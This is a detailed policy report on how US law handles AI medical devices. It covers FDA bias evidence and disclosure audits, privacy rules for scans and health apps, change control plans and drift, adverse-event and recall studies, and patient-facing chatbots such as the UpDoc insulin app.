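In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends collecting evidence on whether a device "benefits all relevant demographic groups (e.g., race, ethnicity, sex, and age) similarly". MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, summarises the draft's advice as finding the sources of bias, reducing them, measuring accuracy in each relevant subgroup and tracking it after sale. Guidance from 2017, which is final but, like the draft, not binding, recommends that makers analyse and report results by age, race and ethnicity.

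Some special controls are binding, including the one on subgroup test cases for triage software. A maker that does not meet it cannot get clearance for that type of device.

The FDA can refuse a device for bias only if it connects the bias to safety and effectiveness, or to equivalence with the predicate. If a tool intended for all adults misses most cases in women, the agency can find that the evidence doesn't support that use. It can then ask for more data or refuse the application, and the maker can narrow the intended use to the patients for whom the tool works.

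A moderate gap in accuracy between groups is harder for the FDA to act on, especially in a 510(k), which compares the new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. If the predicate is also less accurate in women by the same amount, the new device may still be substantially equivalent. Often nobody can tell whether the predicate has the same gap, because its maker never reported results by sex. Bias can therefore pass down a chain of predicates, as lower accuracy can.

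### What public summaries disclose

Several groups have counted how many of the FDA's public documents describe the patients in the test data. The news outlet STAT made the earliest count, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues published the largest audit focused on reporting gaps, a review of 692 devices, in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers a single later year.

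| Devices | Race or ethnicity | Sex or gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 products, 2012 to 2020 | 7 products | 13 products | Not counted |
| 692 devices, 1995 to 2023 | 3.6% | Not compared here | 18.4% |
| 168 devices, 2024 | 15.5% | 43.5% | Not compared here |

The 7 and 13 in the first row come from the 73 products whose makers disclosed how much patient data they used for validation. Muralidharan and colleagues also found that 99.1% of the documents gave no socioeconomic information.

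The share that gave race or ethnicity was about four times higher in 2024 than in the longer period, which suggests that reporting has improved, though part of the rise may come from differences in how the groups counted. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an audit of a set of devices similar to the 692, reports that 95.5% lacked demographic information about the test patients. The two groups probably defined demographic information differently, since 18.4% of documents gave ages. The same audit found no bias assessment for 91.3% of devices. The assessments it found mostly covered sex and age, and often left out race, body mass index and skin tone.

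A summary may also describe who was in the study without giving results for each group, for example by stating that 52% of the test patients were women but not giving the tool's sensitivity in women. Windecker and colleagues found results by sex for 28.7%, and by age for 23.2%, of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study. In Japan, none of the 20 radiology products came with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

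FDA reviewers may have seen more than the summaries contain, but a hospital with mostly Hispanic patients usually cannot tell from public documents whether a tool works as well for them as for other patients.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Congress tried to improve the data from device studies by requiring makers to submit a diversity action plan for many of them, with enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in June 2024, then removed it from its website in January 2025 after President Trump's executive orders on diversity programmes. In February a federal court ordered the government to restore deleted health pages, and the draft went back online. The requirement's start date depends on final guidance, which was due in mid-2025, and the FDA missed that deadline.

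The plans would have had a limited effect on diagnostic AI anyway. Enrolment goals matter little for studies of stored scans, because those studies enrol nobody. The law also exempts some low-risk studies of diagnostic devices.

Another policy covered what hospitals are told about software they already use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic patient record systems. Under a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, vendors of certified systems had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a readmission risk score. People came to call this disclosure a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes included whether the tool used demographic data, what it was not suitable for, and descriptions of the training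 and test data. Vendors also had to describe how they had tried to make the tool fair.

ONC finalised the removal of that requirement in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 28 December and also ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal civil-rights rule already cover the safety of algorithms. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC's final rule, presents the whole package as a way to reduce the burden on developers.

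Before that, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the model card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But ONC still removed the model card.

ONC is probably right that a nurse on a night shift won't read 31 attributes. Nonalgorithmic replies that the cards were mainly for the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys. Some public comments made the same point. Those committees can still ask for the information in a contract, although a small rural hospital has less power to insist on it than a large chain. ONC's claim that the FDA covers safety is also incomplete, because the FDA doesn't review decision-support software that meets the four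 exemption criteria or enforce its rules for many risk scores.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS rule under it bars hospitals and other covered bodies from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that replaced the proposal's wording on clinical AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. Covered bodies must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

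A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the core protections remain in effect. The ruling left the requirements for decision tools in place.

The rule gives limited protection against bias. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it may not cover a network that infers race from an X-ray without being given it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that network, but the hospital would have to notice the problem. Enforcement may also be limited. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Unequal accuracy in a diagnostic tool usually falls into this category.

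When HHS wrote the 2024 rule, it said it might consider what a developer had told a hospital about possible discrimination when judging whether the hospital had made reasonable efforts. The model card was one way developers passed on that information. It therefore helped hospitals follow the civil-rights rule, which ONC has cited as a reason to remove the card.

### What the FDA reviews about data

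The FDA reviews a device's cybersecurity and has rules to protect people who take part in clinical studies, but it does not approve a tool's privacy practices. When it authorises a device, it does not decide whether the maker may sell patients' data, how long the maker may keep their scans or whether its privacy policy is honest.

Congress made cybersecurity a statutory requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Most AI tools that run on a server or phone fit that description. According to the Congressional Research Service, makers must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address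 vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA issued final guidance in February 2026 that partly covers these requirements. Because section 524B is law, the FDA can turn away a submission that lacks the plan.

The 2025 draft guidance also covers threats specific to AI. An attacker might corrupt the training data, or query a model repeatedly to reconstruct information about the patients in its training set. The second attack, known as model inversion, exploits a security flaw to breach patients' privacy. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 54.2% had public summaries that mentioned cybersecurity. The others may not connect to the internet, or their makers may have left the topic out of the summary.

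Secure software can still be bad for privacy. Cybersecurity mainly keeps out people who have no permission to see the data, but many privacy disputes are about how a company with permission uses it. A maker could encrypt every scan, pass every FDA check and still use the scans for a purpose that patients never expected.

In clinical studies, the FDA requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. The consent form must explain how far the investigators will keep records confidential and warn that FDA staff may inspect them. Since January 2024, ethics boards have been able to waive consent for minimal-risk studies that could not practicably go ahead otherwise. These rules protect the people in the study but don't govern the data of patients who use the product later.

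### One scan, from hospital to training set

The main federal health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, which HHS enforces. It covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data on their behalf. HIPAA is relevant if, for example, a hospital takes a CT scan of a patient's head and the company that makes its triage software later wants to train a new version on that scan.

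| Step | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| The hospital takes the scan and a radiologist reads it | HIPAA allows this without written permission because it is treatment |
| The hospital sends the scan to the company's server for triage | HIPAA still applies, and a contract limits what the company may do. Section 524B covers the security of the device |
| The company wants to keep the scan for training | It generally needs the patient's written authorisation, a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, or a contract that lets it remove the patient's identity |
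| The company removes identifying details and adds the scan to its training set | HIPAA no longer applies. The contract, state law and the ban on deceptive business practices remain |
| The company tests the new version for an FDA submission | If the test counts as a clinical investigation, the FDA's rules on consent and ethics review apply |

The fourth step matters most because the scan can then go to other companies without the patient's permission. HIPAA allows two ways to remove identity. The hospital or company can delete 18 types of identifier, including names, full dates, small geographic areas and device serial numbers, or an expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

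Neither method makes identification impossible, particularly for images. In 2019, Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from MRI scans of their heads, and face-recognition software matched 70 of them (83%) to photographs of the right person. The head scan in the table could carry the same risk if the company kept the facial surface, although software can blur or remove it.

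Patients who object have few options, and HIPAA itself gives them no right to sue. One patient sued the University of Chicago and Google because the university had shared records that still contained dates of treatment, which he argued Google could combine with its own location data. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he had not shown a concrete injury.

### One message, typed into an app

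Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. Suppose a woman types "bleeding again, eight weeks pregnant" into a symptom app she found in an app store. If the app company does not work for a hospital or insurer, HIPAA does not protect her message, although many people assume it does.

| Where the message goes | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| To the app company, which has no link to her doctor or insurer | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. Some states have their own health privacy laws |
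| To an app that her hospital provides | HIPAA, with the app company as a business associate |
| From the independent app to an advertising company | The FTC may treat disclosure without her permission as a breach that the company must report. State law may require separate consent |
| From the independent app to her doctor, at her request | HIPAA covers the doctor's copy but not the copy that the app company keeps |

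The FTC, a consumer protection agency, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers apps that keep personal health records and can draw data from more than one source, such as the user's typing and a fitness tracker. The agency first used the rule in 2023, when it accused the drug-discount service GoodRx of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The FTC can also act against the models. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

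In most of these cases, the company had broken a promise or a specific rule. The FTC has a harder time challenging a company that discloses its plans in a long privacy policy. State laws can go further, so the same message is better protected in some states than in others. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than the requested service needs, and it lets residents sue.

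If the app is a device, the FDA may review its accuracy and the security of its connections. That review would not cover whether the company can use the message for advertising.

### When testing for bias needs private data

To find out whether a tool works equally well for different groups, the maker has to know which patients belong to which group. Privacy rules can make that harder, though less often than makers sometimes suggest. HIPAA's 18 identifiers don't include race, ethnicity, sex or age up to 89, so a company can keep all of these in a data set after deleting the names.

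The conflict is sharper for details that the company has to delete. Precise dates help to link a scan with a later diagnosis, which may be the reference standard. Postcodes can show whether a tool does worse for people in poor areas. The groups with too few cases to test easily are also often the ones whose members are easiest to identify. If ten patients of one ethnicity at a rural hospital had the same rare disease, somebody in the town might recognise them even without names. An expert might advise merging them into a group called "other", which protects the patients but makes it impossible to measure the tool's accuracy for their group.

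Requiring consent can also distort the test. If patients with good reason to distrust medical research refuse more often than others, the data will under-represent them. A waiver of consent avoids this, but it means using the data of people who might have said no. For a study of stored scans that reports only accuracy figures, a waiver seems better, since the risk to each person is small and the benefit goes partly to the groups that would otherwise be under-represented.

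Makers can also avoid much of the conflict. HIPAA lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which keeps dates and postcodes, for research if the recipient agrees not to identify anyone. Alternatively, a maker can send its software to the hospital, which runs it and returns only totals, such as 90 cancers detected out of 100 in women. The patient records stay at the hospital, although totals for very small groups could still reveal something about individuals.

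App companies often don't know their users' race. To test for bias, they would have to ask for it, which means collecting more sensitive data, or guess it from names and addresses, which is inaccurate and arguably more intrusive. The EU's AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that they limit access and delete the data afterwards. American law has no general equivalent, so app makers have to work out what each state allows.

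## Changes and monitoring after authorisation

A manufacturer's evidence on accuracy and bias covers one version of a tool, tested on patients from one period. The FDA mostly relies on this evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency evaluates a device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the FDA's frameworks as built for static devices with specific uses.

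That expectation is reasonable for a hip implant, but it fits software badly. A maker can replace a model overnight on every computer that runs it. Even if the maker changes nothing, the patients, scanners and users change.

### Locked models, updates and drift

A **locked model** keeps the same settings while people use it, so the same scan always produces the same result. An **update** is a change to the software, such as retraining the model on more scans or making it work with another camera. A person normally decides when to release an update, but developers can build software that retrains itself as new data arrive, called **continuous learning**.

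**Drift** is a change in how well a tool works because the conditions around it have changed. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the possible causes. The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, but Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, separate two kinds of change:

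- In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning does not. A hospital might buy new X-ray machines whose images have a different contrast from those in the training data.
- In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. If an effective new drug arrives, a risk score built before it will overstate the danger to patients who now take the drug.

The way people use a tool also changes over time. A radiologist who in the first month checks every mark the software makes may accept most of them without a second look by the tenth month.

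A locked model cannot adapt to drift, so the usual remedy is an update. But under the ordinary rules, a maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily do that. For a device with premarket approval, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement. These rules protect patients from careless updates, but they also discourage makers from fixing a model that has become less accurate.

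### The predetermined change control plan

In 2019 the FDA suggested a way round this problem, and in December 2022 Congress wrote it into law as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device, listing changes it may want to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new 510(k) or a supplement. The device must keep its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements for each change and require the maker to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

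Section 515C covers 510(k) clearance and premarket approval. The FDA relies on its De Novo powers to accept plans for new types of device, and Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans through all three routes.

The details are in guidance, which the FDA first finalised in December 2024 and reissued on 18 August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts of the earlier version:

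- a description of each planned change, which the FDA wants to be specific and few in number;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

In the protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and tell users about the update. Suitable changes include retraining the model to improve its accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from new sources, and improving performance in a group of patients for whom data were scarce.

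The FDA reviews the test method in advance but not the test results. The maker runs the tests, keeps the records in its quality system and releases the update. When the maker later files for something else, it should summarise the changes, but the agency doesn't intend to review them again. A plan therefore depends on sound pass marks and on the maker applying them honestly.

If a maker departed from its plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded". Selling it would then be illegal, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

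In an example in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of alarm software for intensive care wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The software's sensitivity may fall slightly, but only within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the maker compared each version with the one before, small losses could add up, as they can in a chain of predicates. Comparing every version with the original keeps the total loss within the margin, however many updates there are.

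As a similar safeguard, Congress requires anyone who uses the device as a predicate to compare their own device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after going through its own 510(k).

The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and for updates that differ from one hospital to another. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. Local updates could help a hospital with unusual patients, but the accuracy figures in the public summary might then be for a version the hospital doesn't have. The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan for updates and that these may change its performance.

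### Two more phones or a thermal camera

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps family doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. The maker tested it with one camera and has an authorised plan to extend it to phones and tablets. The plan sets minimum camera specifications, a test method and a minimum level of performance.

The maker then tests the software on two more phones. Both cameras meet the specifications, and the software performs as well on them as it did on the original camera. The maker updates the labelling, tells users, records the change and releases it without needing a new submission.

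Later the maker wants the software to read images from a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan covers only ordinary two-dimensional cameras, so the maker needs a new submission, however well the software performs. The maker would also need one to sell a version directly to patients, because the plan doesn't cover the risks of people using the software without a doctor.

In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That maker needs a new submission too. Otherwise, a maker could look at the data and then choose the reference standard that gave the better score.

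Change control plans cover only changes the maker chooses to make. A maker that never updates its model doesn't need a plan, and its tool can drift for years without a new review.

### What makers must report

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies mainly on reports of harm. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

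A maker can also recall a device, usually on its own initiative. A recall may remove the product from use or correct it in place, for example with a software patch.

This system suits failures such as a pump stopping or a cable overheating, because somebody sees the failure and can connect it to the device. A wrong answer from diagnostic software is harder to classify. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be working properly, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if the tool gave 100 patients a score of 80% and only 30 had the disease, something would be wrong with it. People report individual cases, and this kind of fault can't be seen in a single case.

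A gradual fall in accuracy can also be very hard to notice in a clinic. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the IDx-DR eye test and 100 of them have diabetic eye disease. At the accuracy in the original trial, the software would flag 87 of those 100 and 94 people without the disease, 181 in all. If drift cut its sensitivity from 87% to 70%, it would flag 164, and the number of missed cases would more than double, from 13 to 30. The clinic would see 17 fewer referrals, the same drop it would see if the share of patients with the disease fell from 10% to just under 8%.

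Patients whose disease the software missed would be told their result was normal. Some might lose sight years later, but few would connect the loss to an old test. If one did, the maker could fairly reply that the software was never expected to find every case.

Doctors who stop trusting a tool may ignore it, as Babic and colleagues point out, and nobody has to report that a product is useless.

### Counting adverse events and recalls

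Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's databases and linked 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these reports, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths. For both deaths, the person who filed the report did not blame the device.

Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Many of the glucose meter reports described user error, such as using expired test strips. Triage software of the same type as ContaCT accounted for only two reports. ContaCT missed about one clot in eight in its own study, so such tools must have missed more than two patients.

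More reports don't necessarily mean a worse product, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and a careful maker may report more. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had reported it, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These are serious gaps for a tool whose accuracy depends on where it is used and who uses it.

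Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted recalls. The table compares their results with those of the other groups:

| | Devices | Adverse-event reports | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | Not counted |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 489, for 36 devices | 40 (5.8%), 113 recalls |
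| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Not counted | 60 (6.3%), 182 recalls |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Not counted | 43 (4.8%) |

Report counts differ partly because the groups used different lists of devices and matched them to the database in different ways. Recall counts also depend on the method. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault in five related products could count as five recalls.

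Three-quarters of the 113 recalls in the second row were for software problems, such as lost scans or scans sent to more than one patient. Others were for faults in the machine, including lubricating grease that showed up as dots or lines on head images. The paper gives one example for each of the 40 recalled devices, and only one of those examples is software with low sensitivity. Either few AI tools lose accuracy after launch or the system rarely detects it when they do. The recall data can't show which is true, but the reporting rules make the second explanation plausible.

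Reports did not always give an early warning either. Ren and colleagues studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, and also searched safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no earlier signal in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though matching by product name may have missed some signals.

### Did untested devices fail sooner?

The study by Lee and colleagues attracted attention because it seemed to show that makers had rushed untested AI to market and then had to recall it. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came in the first 12 months after clearance, about double the rate for all devices with 510(k) clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

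However, the second finding covers recalls at any time. Lee and colleagues did not test whether devices without validation were recalled earlier than the others, so the study doesn't show that missing validation led to early recalls. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

Hardware may be another cause of the link between validation and recalls. In the data from Ren and colleagues, companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. A scanner with built-in AI can fail in many ways unrelated to the AI, and its maker may have had less reason to run a clinical study of the software. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for hardware.

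Ren and colleagues adjusted for it when they modelled the time to recall, and the gap between devices with and without a clinical study shrank. Devices whose documents did not specify whether there had been a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with one, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. This evidence is compatible with a real effect but doesn't establish one.

Hardware may also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too fast, but many large scanner makers are publicly traded, so the type of product could be responsible instead.

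### Monitoring policy since 2024

In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the FDA's powers over AI. The FDA had told the GAO that it needed wider authority to regulate AI devices adequately, according to Akin's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) Reports FDA Expertise is Needed* (2024). The GAO recommended that the FDA tell Congress which specific changes to the law it wanted.

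A year later, in its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA urged makers to plan how they would monitor performance after sale. According to Yoo and Bailey in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the plan would cover how the maker detects a change in accuracy, finds the cause and corrects it. They expect that the agency may one day require such plans, but for now the draft only recommends them.

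In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that makers evaluate many of them mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Its questions included which measures people use, where the data come from, what prompts further evaluation, and how people define and respond to a fall in performance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency said the request was for discussion and proposed no change in policy. It returned to the subject in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

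In the fiscal 2026 appropriations, passed in November 2025, Congress gave the FDA 90 days to assess its existing powers and report which changes to the law, if any, it needs to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after launch. The report was due in February 2026.

The report does not seem to have been published as of early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service described the order in June without mentioning any reply, and a Legis1 article about that briefing treated the report as still to come. The FDA may have sent it to Congress privately, but the public still doesn't know which new powers the agency wants, almost three years after the GAO told it to specify them.

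### Does the FDA need new powers?

Those who want the FDA to have new powers point to a gap in the reporting rules. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, but no general rule requires them to measure how accurate a cleared tool is in use. The FDA can't easily fill this gap during a 510(k) review, because it may ask only for information it needs to judge equivalence. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. They also suggest that regulators consider going beyond adverse-event reports.

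Others think the existing powers are enough. The FDA can write monitoring into the special controls for a device type, and it required DermaSensor's maker to keep testing after launch. It can also attach conditions to a change control plan, and Section 522 of the Act lets it order surveillance of some Class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The American Hospital Association takes a middle position in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, supporting the current framework for clearance but asking the FDA to update adverse-event reporting to cover bias, invented output and drift.

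The argument that the FDA's existing powers are enough to require monitoring is strongest for new types of device, because the agency writes their special controls from scratch. It is weaker for the roughly 1,600 products already on the FDA's list, because the agency would have to change the rules one device type at a time, or argue that a slow loss of accuracy in a triage tool meets the conditions of section 522.

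Measuring sensitivity requires finding the patients whom the tool missed, a practical problem that new powers over makers would not solve. For ContaCT this is fairly easy, because a radiologist reads every scan and a hospital can compare that reading with the software's result. For IDx-DR, someone has to examine people whom the software has cleared. In the example above, the software clears 819 of the 1,000 patients, and 13 of those 819 have the disease. Specialists would have to examine about 400 cleared patients to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 70%.

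A family practice could not do that alone, but 100 practices could each send four patients for follow-up examinations. Someone would have to organise and pay for this, and a maker has little reason to volunteer if the result might be a recall. The data also belong to clinics and hospitals, whose use of medical devices the FDA mostly doesn't regulate. A law that required makers to monitor accuracy would therefore work only if clinics had a reason to share their results, such as payment from insurers for the examinations.

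## Patient-facing tools and generative AI

When IDx-DR gives a patient a negative result, clinic staff are present and could arrange a second examination. Someone who asks an app about chest pain may be the only person who sees the answer. Many newer tools for patients work this way, and a growing number use generative AI, which produces new text, speech or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of results.

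### What changes when the user is a patient

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests that tools for patients may be riskier because patients are less able to check the output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, a patient who reads that a sudden headache probably comes from tension can't check this the way a radiologist can look at an X-ray again. For the same reason, the exemption for decision-support software covers only advice to professionals who can review its basis.

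Patients' questions are also hard to predict. IDx-DR takes four photographs and returns one of a few results, so its maker could test it on a fair sample of the images it would receive in clinics. People can ask a chatbot anything, in any words, and leave out whatever they think doesn't matter. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA acknowledges the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days.

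The way a chatbot answers can change what people do. A warm, confident paragraph may persuade someone having a heart attack to stay at home, when a bare list of possible causes would have sent them to hospital. Long conversations add to the problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking about systems that become more directive as the conversation goes on. For example, a person might ask what a drug is for and, twenty messages later, be told to double the dose.

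### A test with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment that measured how much of a language model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten that doctors had written. They had to name what might be wrong and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked, usually a search engine.

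The investigators also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

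Participants did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, partly because they described their symptoms incompletely, as real patients do. The models mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and many participants then picked a wrong one or forgot the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

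The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain would, and they could report only what was in the description. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. But greater knowledge could hardly have helped participants name conditions, because the old models already scored 95% on that task when working alone. A newer model would have to handle the conversation better, for example by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation. It may well do so, but its examination scores would not show that. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model, but the results did not predict how real people fared.

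### UpDoc, a conversation around a dose calculator

The FDA has cleared one product that gives patients treatment instructions through conversation. The product, UpDoc, is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Its maker filed a 510(k), number K253281, on 29 September 2025, and the FDA (2025) cleared the app 85 days later, on 23 December.

A clinician sets up the patient's treatment plan on a website. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if glucose is too high or too low. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The software's Conversation Service collects this information, and its Clinical Service calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

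The software has limits on what it can do:

- It changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit.
- It raises a dose only after an interval that the clinician chooses, from 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician.
- If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

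UpDoc's product type is "drug dose calculator". The FDA files these calculators under a regulation whose title refers to lung function, which makes the product hard to find by browsing. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose but takes its data from a keypad or a linked glucose meter. UpDoc's company described voice and chat as a key difference from d-Nav.

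The evidence for UpDoc was thin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company tested the software and its cybersecurity and ran human-factors studies, in which patients and clinicians similar to the intended users performed the critical tasks. Reviewers concluded that people could operate UpDoc without errors that would endanger patients. The summary doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes they made.

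This standard is defensible for the calculation. A clinician chose the rule, and engineers can check it exhaustively because it always gives the same dose for the same inputs. The conversation that supplies those inputs is riskier. If a patient says her glucose is 70, below the usual target range of 80 to 130, and the software records 170, it will treat a low reading as a high one. The 20% limit would keep any wrong increase small, but the patient would also miss the advice to eat something sweet. A maker could measure how often the software records spoken numbers wrongly and how much that varies with accent, but neither public document gives such a figure.

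A small trial suggests that this kind of tool can help. In 2023, Nayak and colleagues, including UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, reported on 32 patients, some of whom used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin. Those patients took a median of 15 days to reach their best dose, while most of the comparison group had not reached it when the eight-week trial ended. The FDA did not need this evidence to find UpDoc equivalent to d-Nav.

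The clearance includes a change control plan. The decision summary refers to six categories of permitted change but lists only five: default values and definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features, interface changes and new ways to enter data. Adding Spanish or Mandarin counts as an interface change. After any change, the same inputs must still give the same dose, and the software must pass every test. Replacing the conversational model is not on the list, so whether that needs a new submission depends on the ordinary rules.

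### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

UpDoc calls its product the first patient-facing language model that the FDA has cleared, because patients talk to it in everyday language and a language model handles the conversation. Yet the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that no generative AI device appeared to have authorisation. In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any such device.

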